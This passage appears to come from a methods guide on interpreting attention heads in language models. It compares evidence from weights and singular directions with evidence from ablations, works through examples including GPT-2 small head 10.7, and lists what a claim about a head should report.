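| Spectral sign | Causal effect | Likely explanations | Next test |
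|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The head works as proposed, or it has the sign but affects the output in some other way | Remove only the predicted part, then everything else, and repeat on new prompts |
| Present | Absent | Unused capacity, the wrong prompts, self-repair, or effects that cancel in the average | Measure how much the head writes along the direction on varied text, compare its direct effect with its ablation effect, and look at single prompts |
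| Absent | Present | The signal goes to a later head, uses many weak directions or concerns position, or the ablation damages the model in general | Compare the head's outputs on two prompts in terms of its singular directions, check which later heads can read them, and swap in natural values instead of zeros |
| Absent | Absent | The head doesn't do X, or both tests were too weak | Run the same tests on a head known to do X, and repeat the ablation with possible backup heads removed |

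The pattern in the second row is common. Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 small whose weights implement operations like those of known name movers and negative name movers, but which earlier circuit studies hadn't reported. They suggest that these heads may take part in related tasks. If a head has no effect on IOI, we can't tell whether the model uses its ability in other tasks or never uses it, but recording the head's outputs on general text could help us find out.

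Averages can also hide a real effect. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its contribution over all prompts had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so someone ranking heads by their average would have discarded it. The words associated with its singular vectors were mostly connected with English-speaking countries, which suggested that the head was worth examining on questions about places and languages.

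Token labels are most likely to be at fault in the third row. For example, no list of words would reveal the inhibition heads' position signal, but Merullo and colleagues found it in the weights by checking which directions head 9.9 could read.

Many results fall between "present" and "absent". For head 10.7, the QK table had the correct sign for 95.72% of tokens, but the matching intervention kept 25% of the effect. The most useful conclusion from such a mismatch is that the claim is incomplete, and the size of the gap shows how much is missing.

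### Starting from weights or from behaviour

The best argument for starting from weights is that behavioural tests only cover what someone thought to test. Head 10.7 was called a negative name mover on IOI, an anti-induction head on repeated tokens and a head for recalling facts on false statements. Its weights show the common pattern across the whole vocabulary, without any prompts. A search for components that help with a task can also miss heads that work against the answer. Analysing weights avoids this bias, and in each of the six models Elhelo and Geva studied, 20% to 36% of the heads they classified suppressed at least one relation.

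Starting from the weights also makes the later interventions more convincing, because a researcher who names one direction before the experiment has few other results to choose from if it fails.

The case for starting from behaviour is that weights don't show which terms matter. A researcher could spend weeks labelling terms that the model hardly uses, or that later layers cancel. Studying behaviour also reveals functions that nobody would know to look for in a matrix. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that their method can express only operations on pairs of single tokens, so it will miss idioms and positional features, and that it works poorly in early layers. The method also covers only the OV matrix, so it leaves out what determines where a head attends. Patching found the IOI circuit, most of which lies outside those limits.

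Starting with the weights works better for surveying a whole model, for studying late heads that write words, and for claims about what a head can't do. Starting with behaviour works better when there is a particular answer or failure to explain, or when the heads involved probably signal to one another. The work on head 10.7 suggests a good compromise for a single head, which is to look for its largest effects on a broad sample of text, form a hypothesis, and then examine the weights. This avoids the narrowness of a designed task, and nobody has to label 128 singular terms first.

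Whichever kind of evidence is collected first, the second should be able to contradict it. If a researcher sees a head copy names, then searches its terms for one that mentions names and stops there, the weights add very little evidence.

### What to report

A reader who wants to judge a claim about a head needs to know:

- the model, the head, and whether the claim concerns what the head can do, what it does on some text, or what the output depends on;
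- which matrix the researcher analysed, how they treated layer normalisation, biases and position, and whether the labels came from tokens or from text;
- how many heads and directions they examined before choosing this one, and whether they chose it before or after seeing its effect;
- the prompts, what replaced the head's output, and whether the result is a direct or a total effect;
- the size of the effect at natural strength, on more than one measure, next to the same figure for other heads or directions;
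- what the proposed mechanism leaves unexplained, and which results come from prompts that played no part in forming the claim.

For head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, such a claim might read as follows. The head's weights allow it to suppress most tokens it attends to, though often not function words. On OpenWebText, an ablation that keeps only the suppression of predicted tokens preserves 76.9% of the head's direct effect by KL divergence and 45% by absolute change in loss. Many other late heads score above 50% on similar ablations. When the direction of the predicted token alone determines where the head attends, it accounts for only 25% of the effect, and what else the head responds to is unknown.
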